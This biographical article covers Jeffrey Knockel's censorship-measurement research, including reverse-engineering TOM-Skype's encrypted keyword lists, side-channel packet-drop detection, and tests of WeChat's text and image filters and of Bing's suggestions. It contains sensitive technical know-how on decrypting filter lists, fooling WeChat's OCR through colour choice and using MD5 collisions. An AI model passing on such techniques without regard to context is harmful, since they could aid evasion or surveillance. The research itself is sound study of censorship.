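# Jeffrey Knockel: censorship measurement from the University of New Mexico to the Citizen Lab and Bowdoin College

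## Who is Jeffrey Knockel, and what posts has he held?

Jeffrey Knockel is a computer scientist who studies how companies censor and monitor the people who use their software. He is an assistant professor of computer science at Bowdoin College, a liberal arts college in Maine, and a senior research fellow at the Citizen Lab, a research unit at the University of Toronto's Munk School that studies digital surveillance, censorship and human rights. Most of his work concerns Chinese apps and online services, but his website also lists studies of Amazon's American storefront, the Russian social network VKontakte, and COVID-19 apps launched by the Indonesian and Philippine governments.

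His Bowdoin College faculty page, *Jeffrey Knockel*, divides his research into two tracks. The first is political censorship that companies carry out at the behest of authoritarian governments. The second covers surveillance by states or intimate partners, as well as careless engineering that unintentionally makes mass surveillance possible. Much of the work on both tracks uses reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates from the finished program and its network traffic, without its source code.

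The Citizen Lab is an unusual place for a computer scientist to make a career. Its founder and director, Ron Deibert, is a professor of political science, and Citizen Lab's *People* describes a team of political scientists, security experts, data scientists, lawyers and computer scientists. The lab's eight research areas include censorship, app security and privacy, artificial intelligence, and mass and targeted surveillance.

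### What censorship measurement involves

Censorship measurement means finding out by experiment what a network, app or service blocks, how it does so and when the rules change. Companies and governments rarely publish those rules, so researchers have to work them out from outside. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) describes Internet censorship as limiting what machines inside a particular network environment can reach on the public Internet, and what machines on the public Internet can reach inside that environment. This description fits blocked websites well, but it fits less well the case Knockel has spent much of his time on, in which a person can reach a chat service but the service silently drops some of the messages.

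How researchers can study a filter depends largely on where it runs. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) proposes a taxonomy of modern censorship based on whether it happens on the user's device, in the network, or on the company's server.

In client-side censorship, the app filters messages on the user's own phone or computer. To do this, it needs a list of the words or phrases that make the service block a message, report it, or both. The list is either built into the app or downloaded. A company can encrypt the list, but the app must be able to decrypt it, so someone who reverse-engineers the app can decrypt it too. Knockel and four co-authors reverse-engineered the Chinese social video platform YY and its rivals 9158, Sina Show and GuaGua for *Every Rose Has Its Thorn* (2015). On YY they found keyword surveillance as well as censorship, according to the summary in Citizen Lab's *Jeffrey Knockel*.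 A list obtained this way is exact, and a researcher can fetch it again whenever the company changes it. Knockel's old student page at the University of New Mexico offered two such lists, for the chat programs TOM-Skype and Sina UC, each marked "updated daily".

Server-side censorship runs on the company's machines, which researchers cannot inspect, so they send test content and see what gets through. Knockel, Lotus Ruan and Masashi Crete-Nishihata did this for a 2017 report on the "709 Crackdown", a national campaign against Chinese rights lawyers and activists. According to the Citizen Lab's summary, they found filtered searches on the social network Weibo and blocked keywords and images on the chat app WeChat. Such tests reveal only some of the rules, because they miss any blocked word that nobody thought to try. A filter may also react only to several words together, so researchers can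 know that a message triggers it without immediately knowing which words are responsible. Ruohan Xiong and Knockel published an efficient method for finding the combination in 2019.

A service can use both kinds of filter. *Censorship Chokepoints* cites YY as a case of control at several points at once, so even a complete keyword list extracted from an app may not include everything the service blocks.

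In a 2021 study, Knockel and eight co-authors measured how the Great Firewall, China's national filtering system, interferes with the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numeric addresses. Research at the network level examines packets, the small units in which data travels, more than words. A National Science Foundation grant for censorship research at the University of New Mexico called for measurement at both the packet and application levels, and Knockel's training there covered both.

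### From Albuquerque to Toronto and Maine

Knockel earned all four of his degrees, a BA, a BS, an MS and a PhD, at the University of New Mexico in Albuquerque. Jedidiah Crandall and Jared Saia advised his doctorate.

In *Skype's Been Hijacked in China, and Microsoft Is O.K. With It*, a profile for Bloomberg Businessweek, Vernon Silver (2013) described Knockel as a graduate student who loved solving puzzles but spoke no Chinese and did not follow Chinese politics. He had started researching censorship about two years earlier, when a professor pulled him aside after class and suggested a long-shot project on TOM-Skype, the Chinese version of Skype. Knockel, Crandall and Saia (2011) presented their analysis of its censorship and surveillance, *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures*, that August at a workshop on Free and Open Communications on the Internet (FOCI). He has regularly published there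 since, and in early 2025 his website carried the workshop's call for submissions at the top.

Knockel worked with the Citizen Lab well before he held a position there. On 8 March 2013, the day the Businessweek profile came out, he and the lab's Greg Wiseman presented joint findings on TOM-Skype at Boston University, according to Citizen Lab's *TOM-Skype surveillance research in Bloomberg Business Week* (2013). A journal article followed in July. He also spoke at the lab's summer institute in 2013 and 2014. His 2013 talk was titled "Running Software in Albuquerque to Measure Censorship Anywhere".

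Knockel's project in Toronto was funded by the Information Controls Fellowship Program, which the Open Technology Fund, a US-government-funded body that supports work against online censorship, set up in 2014 and ran jointly with the Citizen Lab. Deibert explained on a mailing list that applicants would propose a project and pick a host organization, which would then choose among the proposals. Senior fellowships were to last a year and seasonal ones less. The fund named Knockel, then a PhD student and research assistant, as one of 11 new fellows. He would improve methods for testing connectivity over IP and TCP, the basic protocols that carry Internet traffic. The University of Washington's computer science department, UW CSE (2015), reported the same cohort on 19 March 2015, and according to the fund's own announcement the fellows were already at work. Knockel's student page lists his award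 as a senior fellowship held at the Citizen Lab, so a one-year term would have run until about the beginning of 2016.

The fellowship led to work beyond its brief. Knockel published on network measurement in 2015, including a paper with Crandall and Xu Zhang on finding machines hidden behind firewalls. But the Open Technology Fund highlighted a different project in a monthly report, the study of the four video platforms, which he wrote with Jason Q. Ng, another fellow in his cohort, and others. Bill Marczak and Moses Karanja, also from that group of 11, are on the Citizen Lab's staff list today. The scheme continues under the name Information Controls Research Program, and the lab is again a host in 2026, according to Citizen Lab's *Call for Applications*.

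According to his website, Knockel defended his computer science dissertation in 2017. Crandall dates the PhD to 2018 in *Students*, a list of former doctoral students. Both dates could be correct if the university conferred the degree the year after the defence. In May 2018, Knockel gave an invited talk, "Speaking Truth to Power", at the convocation of New Mexico's School of Engineering.

By the time Crandall drew up that list, Knockel was a postdoctoral fellow at the Citizen Lab. ChinaFile's *Jeffrey Knockel*, a contributor's page last updated in June 2020, lists him as a research associate. His own website listed him as a senior research associate in early 2025, as does InfoconDB's *Jeffrey Knockel*, an undated conference biography. He may have been promoted well before these dates. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga invited him to speak about Chinese messaging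 apps in March 2019, and in August 2024 he presented work on Chinese keyboard apps at DEF CON, the hacker conference in Las Vegas.

The Bowdoin appointment dates from 2025, the year beside his name in Bowdoin College's *Officers of Instruction, Instructional Staff, Emeriti Faculty, and Coaches*. He is still affiliated with the Citizen Lab, whose staff list now has him under affiliated faculty as a senior research fellow. His Citizen Lab profile gives his title as "research fellow".

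The bibliography *Jeffrey Knockel* lists at least 30 papers from 2011 to 2025. Nearly all are about networks, security or censorship. The exceptions are three papers on DrugCentral, an online drug database he co-authored.

### The people he has worked with

Almost all of Knockel's publications have co-authors, partly because the research requires different kinds of expertise. An engineer can extract a list of Chinese keywords from an app without reading Chinese, but only someone who knows the language and the politics can explain what the keywords refer to and why a censor would care about them.

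Jedidiah Crandall, the adviser who researched Internet censorship, has written papers with Knockel for longer than anyone else, from the TOM-Skype paper of 2011 to a 2024 study of attacks on virtual private networks. Knockel has also written papers with several of Crandall's other doctoral students, including Roya Ensafi, Xu Zhang and Antonio Espinoza. In *Q and A with Jed Crandall* (2015), an interview with the university's student newspaper, the Daily Lobo, Crandall called surveillance the biggest threat to Internet freedom. He said that censorship is "relatively easy to expose" and that everyday people care about it because it affects them, whereas surveillance happens silently and mostly affects a small number of people who are already at risk. Knockel's research has covered censorship and surveillance together from the beginning.

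Jared Saia, the other adviser, is a theorist. The University of New Mexico's *Jared Saia* lists his interests as distributed algorithms, security and game theory, particularly how large groups can function without a leader. Besides the TOM-Skype paper, he and Knockel wrote a 2013 paper with George Saad on networks that repair themselves after Byzantine faults, in which some components misbehave in arbitrary ways and may send false information to the rest. This paper is among Knockel's furthest from his work on Chinese chat programs.

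Knockel's earliest regular collaborator in Toronto was Masashi Crete-Nishihata, whom the conference site Cyber Dialogue listed in 2014 as the Citizen Lab's research manager. He co-authored the 2013 article that tracked TOM-Skype and Sina UC over time, and then many studies of Chinese platforms. He also wrote a 2015 paper with Crandall and Knockel on the ethics of censorship measurement. The field raises technical and ethical questions because measuring censorship can involve other people's computers.

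Lotus Ruan joined them on a November 2016 report about how WeChat applied different censorship policies to accounts in China and abroad. She co-wrote much of the WeChat research that followed, and in 2022 she and Knockel wrote two reports, one on Microsoft Bing's search suggestions and one on the engravings Apple allows on its products. They published some of their work with Crete-Nishihata in *The China Quarterly* and *China Information*, both China studies journals.

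Ron Deibert, the head of the lab, has also co-authored reports with Knockel. In 2016 the two of them and Adam Senft published a series of reports on Chinese web browsers. In the one on QQ Browser, they found that its Windows and Android versions sent personally identifiable data with no encryption or encryption that was easy to undo, and did not adequately protect software updates. Deibert also co-authored later reports on WeChat and on stalkerware, software that people install to spy on a partner.

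Knockel's main collaborator in his recent work on encryption is Mona Wang, who has held an Information Controls fellowship at the Citizen Lab. Since 2023 they have examined how WeChat protects its traffic, how the social media app RedNote handles network security, and whether Chinese keyboard apps leak what people type. Many people type Chinese by spelling words in Latin letters, using a system called pinyin, and cloud-based keyboards send those keystrokes to a server that suggests characters. In their best-known study of the three topics, published by the Citizen Lab, they looked for weaknesses in such apps from nine vendors, including Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi, that would let an eavesdropper on the network read the keystrokes.

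Knockel and a more recent co-author, Mohamed Ahmed, presented a short paper in July 2024 on how online censorship affects large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Ahmed was also on the team that published a report on Amazon that November. The team found 17,050 products that the company would not ship to at least one region of the world, most commonly books.

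## What did he work out as a doctoral student in New Mexico?

Knockel began working on TOM-Skype in April 2011. TOM-Skype came out of a joint venture that Skype and TOM Online, a Chinese mobile Internet company, had formed in 2005. People in China who went to Skype's website landed on TOM's instead and downloaded a modified version of Skype. It looked like the original and connected to the same worldwide network, but it also checked text chats against a keyword list.

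Crandall pointed Knockel to *Breaching Trust* (2008), a report on the program by Nart Villeneuve, then a fellow at the Citizen Lab. Villeneuve had found messages that TOM-Skype had copied to a server in China, where anyone could download them. He did not have the keyword list, but he could see that the messages touched on subjects such as Taiwanese independence and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. Many also contained very common words, and GreatFire's *China listening in on Skype* reports that he suspected something besides keywords, perhaps particular usernames, was triggering the copying.

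### Breaking the lists open

Knockel and his colleagues could reach the list because TOM had little choice but to store it on users' computers. Skype sent encrypted messages directly between those computers, so TOM had to filter them there. In the slides for their 2011 talk, the researchers wrote that they "got lucky with TOM-Skype".

Each copy of TOM-Skype came with a built-in list and downloaded a newer one, also encrypted, when it started. Knockel redirected the program's lookup of the download server's address to his own server, so TOM-Skype loaded whatever list he gave it.

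Knockel started with the real list and a word that Villeneuve knew the program blocked, "fuck". He deleted half the list and sent the word in a chat message. If TOM-Skype still blocked it, the word's entry was in the remaining half, and if not, it was in the deleted half. About nine rounds are enough to search 442 entries. The entry was 77B543CE52.

Next he altered the entry and watched what the program blocked. When he changed the final 52 to 53, the program blocked "fucl". When he changed the entry to 77B341CC50, it blocked "duck". Changing the last letter altered only the last byte, but changing the first letter altered every byte after the opening 77, which suggests that each byte depends on the one before it. Knockel told Silver that the whole process took about a week.

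The rule that Knockel and colleagues recovered is short:

P(i) = (C(i) XOR 0x68) − C(i−1), modulo 255

C stands for the encrypted bytes and P for the readable ones. The prefix "0x" marks a number in hexadecimal, or base 16, where two characters make up one byte. XOR compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. "Modulo 255" means, in practice, that 255 is added to any negative result. The first encrypted byte is only a starting value, so an encrypted entry is always one byte longer than the original word.

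One of the entries on the slides is 9B 1A 82 54 6F. The first readable byte comes from 1A and the 9B before it:

1. In binary, 1A is 00011010 and 68 is 01101000. XOR gives 01110010, which is 72 in hexadecimal and 114 in ordinary decimal numbers.
2. The preceding byte, 9B, is 155 in decimal, and 114 − 155 = −41.
3. Adding 255 gives 214, or D6 in hexadecimal.

The other three bytes work the same way:

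| Encrypted byte | After XOR with 68 (decimal) | Minus the preceding byte | Readable byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 234 | 234 − 26 = 208 | D0 |
| 54 | 60 | 60 − 130 = −70, so 185 | B9 |
| 6F | 7 | 7 − 84 = −77, so 178 | B2 |

In GBK, a standard encoding for Chinese characters, D6 D0 B9 B2 reads 中共, the usual abbreviation for the Chinese Communist Party.

Later versions used AES, a strong standard cipher, but versions 5.0 and 5.1 reused a key that other researchers had already published for version 2.5. Reading the reports that the program sent back to TOM was harder, because in older versions the main Skype program encrypted them, and it crashed if anyone attached a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. The program checked the system time just before it encrypted a report. The researchers intercepted that request with their own code and made the program sleep for several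 seconds, which gave them time to attach a debugger, freeze everything else and read the key from the program's instructions.

A decrypted report from these older versions contained the sender's username, the whole message, the date and time, and a digit showing whether the message was outgoing or incoming.

### What the lists contained

Versions 3.6 to 4.2 had the same 108 words built in and downloaded the same list of 442. They hid blocked messages from the chat window and history, and did not send outgoing ones. Versions 5.0 and 5.1 had a different list, which the researchers translated and sorted. About 35 percent of it was political, 15 percent was sexual, and another 10 percent named news and information sources such as the BBC's Chinese service. Some entries were whole phrases from instructions for the "Jasmine" protests of early 2011, including a meeting point outside a McDonald's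 in Chengdu.

Version 5.1 also downloaded a list of 158 words that made it report a message without blocking it. Nearly all concerned the demolition of homes in Beijing, where people had reportedly been forced out to make room for new construction. Five others referred to a Protestant church that held illegal outdoor services, and two appeared to be company names. A researcher who sent test messages and checked which ones arrived would have missed this list, because messages containing its words were still delivered.

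### The five conjectures

Knockel, Crandall and Saia used the lists to propose five conjectures that other researchers could test. They did not expect all five to be true.

Their effectiveness conjecture is that blocking a keyword reduces how often people reach content containing it or related words, despite attempts to evade censorship. Their evidence was that the protest documents quoted in the lists were rare online. In July 2011, the exact phrase "Hold a microphone to indicate liberty", from instructions for the Jasmine protests, returned only nine results on Google's US site, which did not filter results for China. This is weak evidence, since the documents might have stayed obscure without censorship. The researchers also noted that people had posted other copies that paraphrased the blocked phrases or broke them up with dashes. An exact search would not find those copies.

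The spread skew conjecture holds that censored memes spread differently from uncensored ones. It came from Google search data for "two girls one cup", an obscene video. Chinese searches peaked lower than English ones and tailed off more slowly. But the English term had 32 times the traffic of the most popular Chinese version, and the researchers warned against reading much into the comparison.

The researchers' third conjecture was that keyword censorship works better when people do not know the keywords and believe they are being watched. The only support they offered was that TOM had gone to some trouble to hide its lists and its reports. They also conjectured that censors choose different kinds of keywords for direct communication between users than for services that run through a central server. They based this on the unusually high share of names of people and places in TOM-Skype's list.

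The neologism conjecture is that invented words help people evade a filter, but censors often find out about them. The lists already included "Oscar best actor winner", a nickname for premier Wen Jiabao, who had appeared to cry insincerely on television. People also wrote "32 + 32" or "8 squared" to avoid "64", which refers to the Tiananmen Square killings of June 4, 1989. The slides gave these as examples that the censors had not caught.

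### Twenty-one months of lists

When Knockel presented the work in August 2011, an audience member asked whether the team was keeping old copies of the lists. Knockel said yes, and that they might analyze the changes later (Jones 2011, in *USENIX Workshop on Free and Open Communications on the Internet (FOCI '11)*). That analysis became *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China* (Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, 2013), a First Monday article written with the Citizen Lab. The team downloaded TOM-Skype's lists daily from April 2011 and Sina UC's from that August, continuing until the end of January 2013. Sina UC had no defences against reverse engineering, so the team could read its key as the program loaded it.

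The 88 lists contained 4,256 different keywords, and only 138 of them, 3.2 percent, appeared in both programs. Crandall and colleagues concluded that the government had probably given the companies general guidance and left the details to them, rather than handing them a common list. Sina UC, for example, had 190 keywords about the Tiananmen killings, while TOM-Skype had 95. The lists also included wordplay that the censors had caught, such as "32x2", "6.2+2" and "May 35th".

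The timing of changes followed no consistent pattern. On 19 December 2012, the day the media reported the arrest of 500 people linked to a religious group called the Church of Almighty God, TOM-Skype added four related keywords. It added 24 keywords about a Ferrari crash three days after the crash killed a senior official's son on 18 March 2012. Yet keywords about the Wenzhou train crash, which killed 40 people in July 2011, took eight months to appear, by which time Zhang Dejiang, the vice premier criticized over the rescue, had just become party chief in Chongqing. TOM-Skype added the Ferrari and train crash keywords on the same day, 21 March 2012, along with nine about a Tibetan monk who had set himself on fire a week earlier. The delays may therefore reflect when TOM did a large update as much as how urgent it considered each event.

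The team found almost no keywords about other major events. There were none about the protests over censorship at the newspaper Southern Weekly in January 2013, and only four about the 2012 party congress that brought Xi Jinping to power, all added 18 months in advance.

Some updates were plainly mistakes. In September 2012, TOM added words about the islands that China and Japan both claim, but encrypted them in a format that the program no longer used, so they had no effect. It added them again the next day with the same error.

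The most important change was from blocking messages to monitoring them. In April 2011, TOM removed 69 Jasmine keywords from the censorship list for versions 5.0 and 5.1, and in May it added 75 to the surveillance-only list for 5.1. Censorship lists for the newer versions eventually shrank to one keyword. In an interview for CIO's *Skype instant messaging in China is censored, spied upon*, Knockel called surveillance without blocking "much sneakier and harder to detect". Sina UC's message lists also shrank to one keyword each in September 2012. The researchers thought it implausible that Sina had stopped censoring and suggested it might have moved to surveillance on its own servers, which their method could not detect.

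Both programs were small. TOM-Skype had about 2.1 million daily users in 2011, compared with 190 million for QQ Chat, the market leader. The lists were a complete record of the filtering built into the two programs, but they could not show how most people in China were censored.

### The argument with Microsoft

Microsoft bought Skype in 2011, which gave it a stake in the joint venture. It was a founding member of the Global Network Initiative, a group set up to protect privacy and free expression online. In March 2013 Knockel told Silver that he "would hope for more" from Microsoft and wanted it to say whether it approved of TOM-Skype's surveillance. He had found that newer versions of TOM-Skype reported the recipient of a message as well as the sender. People outside China who used ordinary Skype could therefore be monitored whenever they chatted with someone on TOM-Skype.

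Skype had told American investors in April 2011 that TOM filtered and stored messages, so the basic facts were not in dispute. Microsoft told Silver that TOM, as majority partner, had procedures to meet its obligations under local law, but did not answer Knockel's question. In a fuller reply to CIO, Microsoft added, "Even as a minority partner we understand we also have responsibilities." Microsoft said it was working on changes but did not specify any.

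Ethan Zuckerman, who directed the Center for Civic Media at MIT, saw no reason to think Microsoft was acting in bad faith. But he pointed out in WNYC Studios' *Microsoft and Global Network Initiative* that Skype had known about the problem since 2008 and had neither left the partnership nor stopped offering text chat in China. He worried that discussions within the initiative could become a way to delay a decision on either step.

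In On the Media's *Cracking Chinese Skype's Surveillance Code*, Knockel acknowledged a limit of his findings about TOM: "We don't know what they do with this information after they get it."

Skype ended the venture that November and found a new Chinese partner, as Firstpost's *Microsoft blocks censorship of Skype in China* (2013) reported. Activists and rights groups had also pressed Skype in an open letter in January, so Knockel's findings were only one source of pressure. He wrote on his University of New Mexico project page that he had found no added censorship or surveillance in the new version. But he warned that Microsoft could still read messages passing through its servers, and he recommended encrypted alternatives such as Signal.

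### Detecting blocks between two distant machines

Researchers can't learn what a country's network blocks from a keyword list inside an app. To measure that, they had usually needed a computer on one end of the connection. In *Detecting Intentional Packet Drops on the Internet via TCP/IP Side Channels*, Ensafi, Knockel and colleagues (2013) found a way to test the connection between two machines without controlling either of them.

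Their method, a side channel, infers hidden activity from a visible side effect. Packets carry an identification number, and some computers number all their packets from a single counter. Anyone who contacts such a computer twice can see roughly how many packets it sent in between. The researchers picked one of these computers in China as the client, and a server elsewhere. They checked the client's counter repeatedly while sending the server connection requests with the client's address forged as the return address.

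If nothing blocks the traffic, the server replies to the client. The client never opened a connection, so it sends back a rejection, and its counter goes up by one for each forged request. If a firewall drops the server's replies, the client has nothing to reject and the counter does not rise. If the firewall drops the client's rejections, the server gets no response and resends its reply, typically sending it three to six times in all. The client rejects every copy, so its counter rises faster. The counter therefore shows whether packets are being dropped and in which direction.

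Other traffic on a real computer also moves the counter. The team watched each client for 100 seconds before sending any forged requests and for 100 seconds while sending five per second, then used a statistical model to separate the effect of the forged requests from the noise.

They tested the method on Tor, a network that hides what its users visit and that China blocks. In 3,012 usable measurements between Chinese clients and Tor's directory servers, they found blocking in 2,704 and none in 19, and the rest were unclear. Of all the blocked connections to those servers in the study, 98 percent came from China. This agrees with earlier measurements from inside the country. The method can miss some blocking, though. For example, if a firewall breaks a connection by sending forged rejections, the result looks the same as no blocking.

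### People who never agreed to take part

Ensafi and colleagues estimated that about 1 percent of all Internet addresses could serve as "conscripted measurement machines" without their owners' knowledge. A client might appear to a censor to be contacting a forbidden server, and the client's owner could come under suspicion.

The researchers considered their tests safe because China had no history of persecuting people for trying to reach Tor, but they warned others not to repeat the tests elsewhere without studying the local risks. In *On the ethics of soliciting measurements and informed consent*, a discussion on the ooni-dev mailing list, one contributor argued that the tests were unlikely to mislead a censor because the two machines never complete a connection or exchange data. That depends on how closely the censor looks, since Ensafi and colleagues had pointed out that summary traffic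 records could make the two machines appear to be communicating.

The issue became pressing with Encore, a separate project that measured censorship by making people's computers, without their consent, try to visit sites that might be blocked. When its creators submitted a paper to SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, reviewers valued the technique but worried about the lack of consent, according to Bit by Bit's *Encore*. SIGCOMM then hosted a research ethics workshop, which the Oxford Internet Institute led and 55 people attended.

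Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and Knockel wrote *Forgive Us Our SYNs* (2015) for that workshop. A SYN is the packet that opens a connection. Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, summarizes some of the paper's points in an online research collection. One is that the OpenNet Initiative had measured filtering from users' own computers in 77 countries for more than ten years without any participant being arrested or intimidated. That record is reassuring about the risk, but those users had taken part in the project, while the owners of conscripted machines had no chance to refuse.

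The paper also proposed ways to make the tests safer. According to Lantern, researchers can measure a router near the client instead of someone's computer, or test a whole block of neighbouring addresses so that no single person stands out. Both approaches make it harder for a censor to blame an individual for the traffic, though neither involves getting anyone's consent.

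## What did his Citizen Lab research find?

### Who writes the keyword lists

Chinese law makes companies responsible for what people post on their services, but it describes forbidden content in vague terms such as "disrupting social order and stability". The small overlap between TOM-Skype's and Sina UC's keyword lists had suggested that each company turned those terms into keywords itself, but a handful of chat programs and video platforms was too small a sample to test the idea properly.

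Many mobile games check player names and chat messages against a list of banned keywords stored in the game itself. The Chinese version of Temple Run 2, for example, rejected "Xi Jinping" as a user name. For *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games*, Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata (2017) collected 836 games from an app store in China. They searched the games' files for sensitive words such as "falun" and for labels that a programmer might give a filter, such as "blacklist" or "dirty". They found 132 lists in 113 of the games, which together contained 152,114 different keywords.

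If city or provincial officials wrote the lists, games from the same city should have similar ones. If regulators wrote a list for each genre, games in the same genre should have similar lists, and if regulators revised their demands over time, games approved around the same date should have similar lists. If companies wrote the lists, those of games from the same publisher or developer should be similar. The researchers scored the similarity of each pair of lists, then used a Mantel test to check whether pairs of games that shared a feature also tended to have similar lists. The test gives a correlation between −1 and 1, where 0 means no relationship.

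The correlations for city and genre were both close to zero. The correlation was 0.15 for sharing a publisher, 0.17 for sharing a developer, and 0.16 for having a similar approval date. But half of the games were their publisher's only game in the sample, so the team repeated the test with 574 games from popular publishers and developers. In the second test, the effect of the approval date disappeared, while the correlations for publisher and developer rose to 0.21 and 0.23.

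These correlations are weak, so a shared publisher or developer accounts for only a small part of the variation. They are still more consistent with companies writing the lists than with any alternative tested. Some lists also included the names of competing games, such as Ragnarok Online, which a government office would have little reason to ban. Game companies must, however, submit their keyword lists to regulators and can lose their licences. In Citizen Lab's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017), Knockel said that responsibility for deciding what to censor "is really just pushed down" from the government.

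### Two sets of rules in one app

WeChat, owned by the Chinese company Tencent, had 806 million monthly users in 2016 and filtered their messages on its servers. For Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016), Ruan, Knockel, Ng and Crete-Nishihata tested it with 26,821 keywords they had already taken from other Chinese apps. They sent the keywords from accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers, in private chats and in groups that included accounts registered in Canada and the United States.

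In the group tests, the researchers pasted in several hundred keywords at a time. If the message disappeared, they narrowed it down by halves, as Knockel had done with TOM-Skype's list. This often led them to a set of words that WeChat blocked together but allowed separately, such as "six four", "student" and "democracy movement". WeChat therefore blocked a message in Chinese in which the sender mentioned having a birthday on June 4, being a student, and reading a book about democracy movements.

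The team found 174 blocked entries, 95 of them single phrases and 79 combinations. More than half concerned the Tiananmen Square killings. Only one concerned pornography, although the sample included thousands of words about sex, drugs, weapons and gambling. In private chats, the June tests found only "Falun Gong" blocked, in Simplified and Traditional characters, and by August WeChat allowed both. The researchers suggested that WeChat filtered group chats more heavily because a message there could reach up to 500 people.

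WeChat's filter applied only to accounts registered with mainland Chinese phone numbers, and it stayed on if the user later moved abroad and linked a foreign number. In 2013, WeChat had notified users when it blocked a message, but it no longer did, so the sender and the recipient could find out only by comparing their chat histories.

The researchers could not tell whether Tencent meant the filter to keep applying to people who went abroad. This might have been an oversight, or a side effect of keeping other China-only features, such as mobile payments, on for travellers. Tencent told AFP (2016) that it "respects and complies to local laws and regulations" where it operates, which does not explain why Chinese rules should apply to someone living in Canada.

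The 174 entries are a minimum, because the team tested only words that other companies had already censored. The rules also changed quickly. In September 2016, Xi Jinping misread a classical phrase in a speech and said "loosen clothing" instead of "be lenient to farmers". By 6 September, WeChat was blocking the misreading in private and group chats.

### How WeChat recognizes a forbidden picture

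When people cannot send a phrase as text, they can send a picture of it. Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This* (2018) examined how WeChat filtered images in Moments, a feed similar to Facebook's timeline. Knockel and his colleagues started with political images that WeChat already censored, then tested series of images to see which ones the filter let through.

They found two filters. One uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read text inside the image. It converts the image to greyscale, then merges separate patches into characters. Coloured text on an equally bright background disappears in greyscale, so the filter misses it, although a person can still read it in the original image.

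The other filter checks whether a picture resembles one on a blacklist. According to Citizen Lab's *How WeChat Filters Images for One Billion Users*, it does not use machine learning to classify what an image shows, so it does not try to recognize, say, a protest. The researchers found weaknesses in both filters that let them post images that looked similar to forbidden ones.

Analyzing an image takes time, which is a problem in a live chat. Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This 2* (2019) found that Tencent dealt with this by keeping an index of sensitive files' hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file even slightly normally produces a different one. When someone first sent a sensitive image, WeChat could let it through, analyze it afterwards and add its hash to the index, then block the next copy immediately.

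### Files sent between accounts outside China

The index gave Knockel and his colleagues a way to detect surveillance that left no visible sign. WeChat did not block political files sent between accounts registered outside China, but it might still be analyzing them. For Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), they tested this in three steps:

1. They made a sensitive file that nobody had sent on WeChat before. The documents contained the name "Falun Gong" and a random string of characters. The images were copies of a cartoon of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident and Nobel laureate, with random data added at the end of the file. The extra data changed the hash but not the picture.
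2. They sent the file to a group whose members all had accounts registered to Canadian phone numbers.
3. They sent the same file to a second group, which included one account registered in China, and checked whether that account received it.

WeChat never immediately blocked a new document, so if it blocked one in the third step, it must have analyzed the document when the Canadian accounts shared it. The researchers compared the results with those for files they sent directly to the second group.

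| Test | Blocked after a file went to the international group first | Blocked without that step |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents | 3 of 3 | 0 of at least 100 |
| Sensitive images | 60 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Harmless images with the same hash as a sensitive one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The result for sensitive images was less clear, because by then WeChat could recognize many new images on the spot. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tries, but the researchers also designed a test that did not depend on statistics. WeChat used MD5, an old hash function with a known flaw that lets people create two different images with the same hash. The researchers sent 20 sensitive images to the international group, then sent 20 harmless images with matching hashes to the group with the Chinese account. WeChat blocked all of the harmless images, but it blocked none when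 the team had not sent the sensitive versions first. The earlier messages between Canadian accounts must therefore have put the hashes on the index.

Recalling a message did not undo this. The researchers sent ten documents to an international group, five of them from an account registered in Belgium, and immediately recalled them. An hour later, WeChat blocked all ten from reaching the Chinese account.

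The method could not show whether WeChat also monitored text messages between international accounts, or how long it had been analyzing files. The researchers also found no evidence that the Chinese government had ordered the analysis. One possible reason they gave for it is that if people in China can't discuss a banned subject, their messages provide few examples for updating the filter.

Tencent's international data protection office did not reply to letters in January and February 2020. When a member of the team requested their own data under Canadian privacy law, the company provided account details and contacts but nothing about hashes. After the report came out, WeChat said that content shared among its international users was private, which is hard to reconcile with the test of the harmless images.

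### Chinese censorship in Bing's suggestions

Knockel and Ruan found a similar leak across borders at an American company, Microsoft, whose search engine Bing suggests ways to complete a search as people type. For Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022), they tested these suggestions in December 2021 with the names of people who had popular Wikipedia articles, 97,698 in English letters and 7,186 in Chinese characters. They typed each name without its last letter, in full, and with a space after it. They counted a name as censored if Bing never suggested it even though Bing's own data showed at least 35 searches for it over six months in the region being tested.

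On Bing's US site in English, 32 of the Chinese-character names met this test, and 30 belonged to people who were politically sensitive in China, mostly Communist Party leaders. This could have been because Chinese politicians make up a large share of the popular names, so Knockel and Ruan randomly picked 120 equally popular uncensored names for comparison. Only 11 of these were politically sensitive.

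The researchers compared the two groups with Fisher's test, which calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if censorship were unrelated to politics. The combined sample had 152 names, 41 of them political. A random selection of 32 would contain about nine political names, but 30 of the 32 censored names were political. The probability of getting 30 or more by chance is 2.61 × 10⁻²⁰. The researchers chose the cutoff of 35 searches after seeing which names it captured, and they sorted the censored names before picking the comparison group. Both choices could have influenced the result, but hardly enough to explain a difference this large.

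The evidence for names in English letters was weaker. Most of the censored names were connected with pornography or erotic modelling, and Bing also hid people such as Dick Cheney, apparently because of the word "dick". Only 11 of 641 censored names were politically sensitive in China, compared with 1 of 120 uncensored names, and the test was inconclusive. Knockel and Ruan then looked only at names in pinyin, to check whether Bing was just bad at suggesting them. All eight censored pinyin names were political, compared with 18 of 120 uncensored ones. The probability of this happening by chance is about one in a million, though the sample included only eight censored names.

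Microsoft replied on 17 May 2022, two days before publication. It said that some of the December results no longer appeared, and that it had found and fixed a misconfiguration that kept valid suggestions from showing. The next day, the researchers tested every date in the year, written out in words. On the US site, "june fourth" was the only date for which Bing offered no suggestions, so Microsoft had not removed all of the political censorship.

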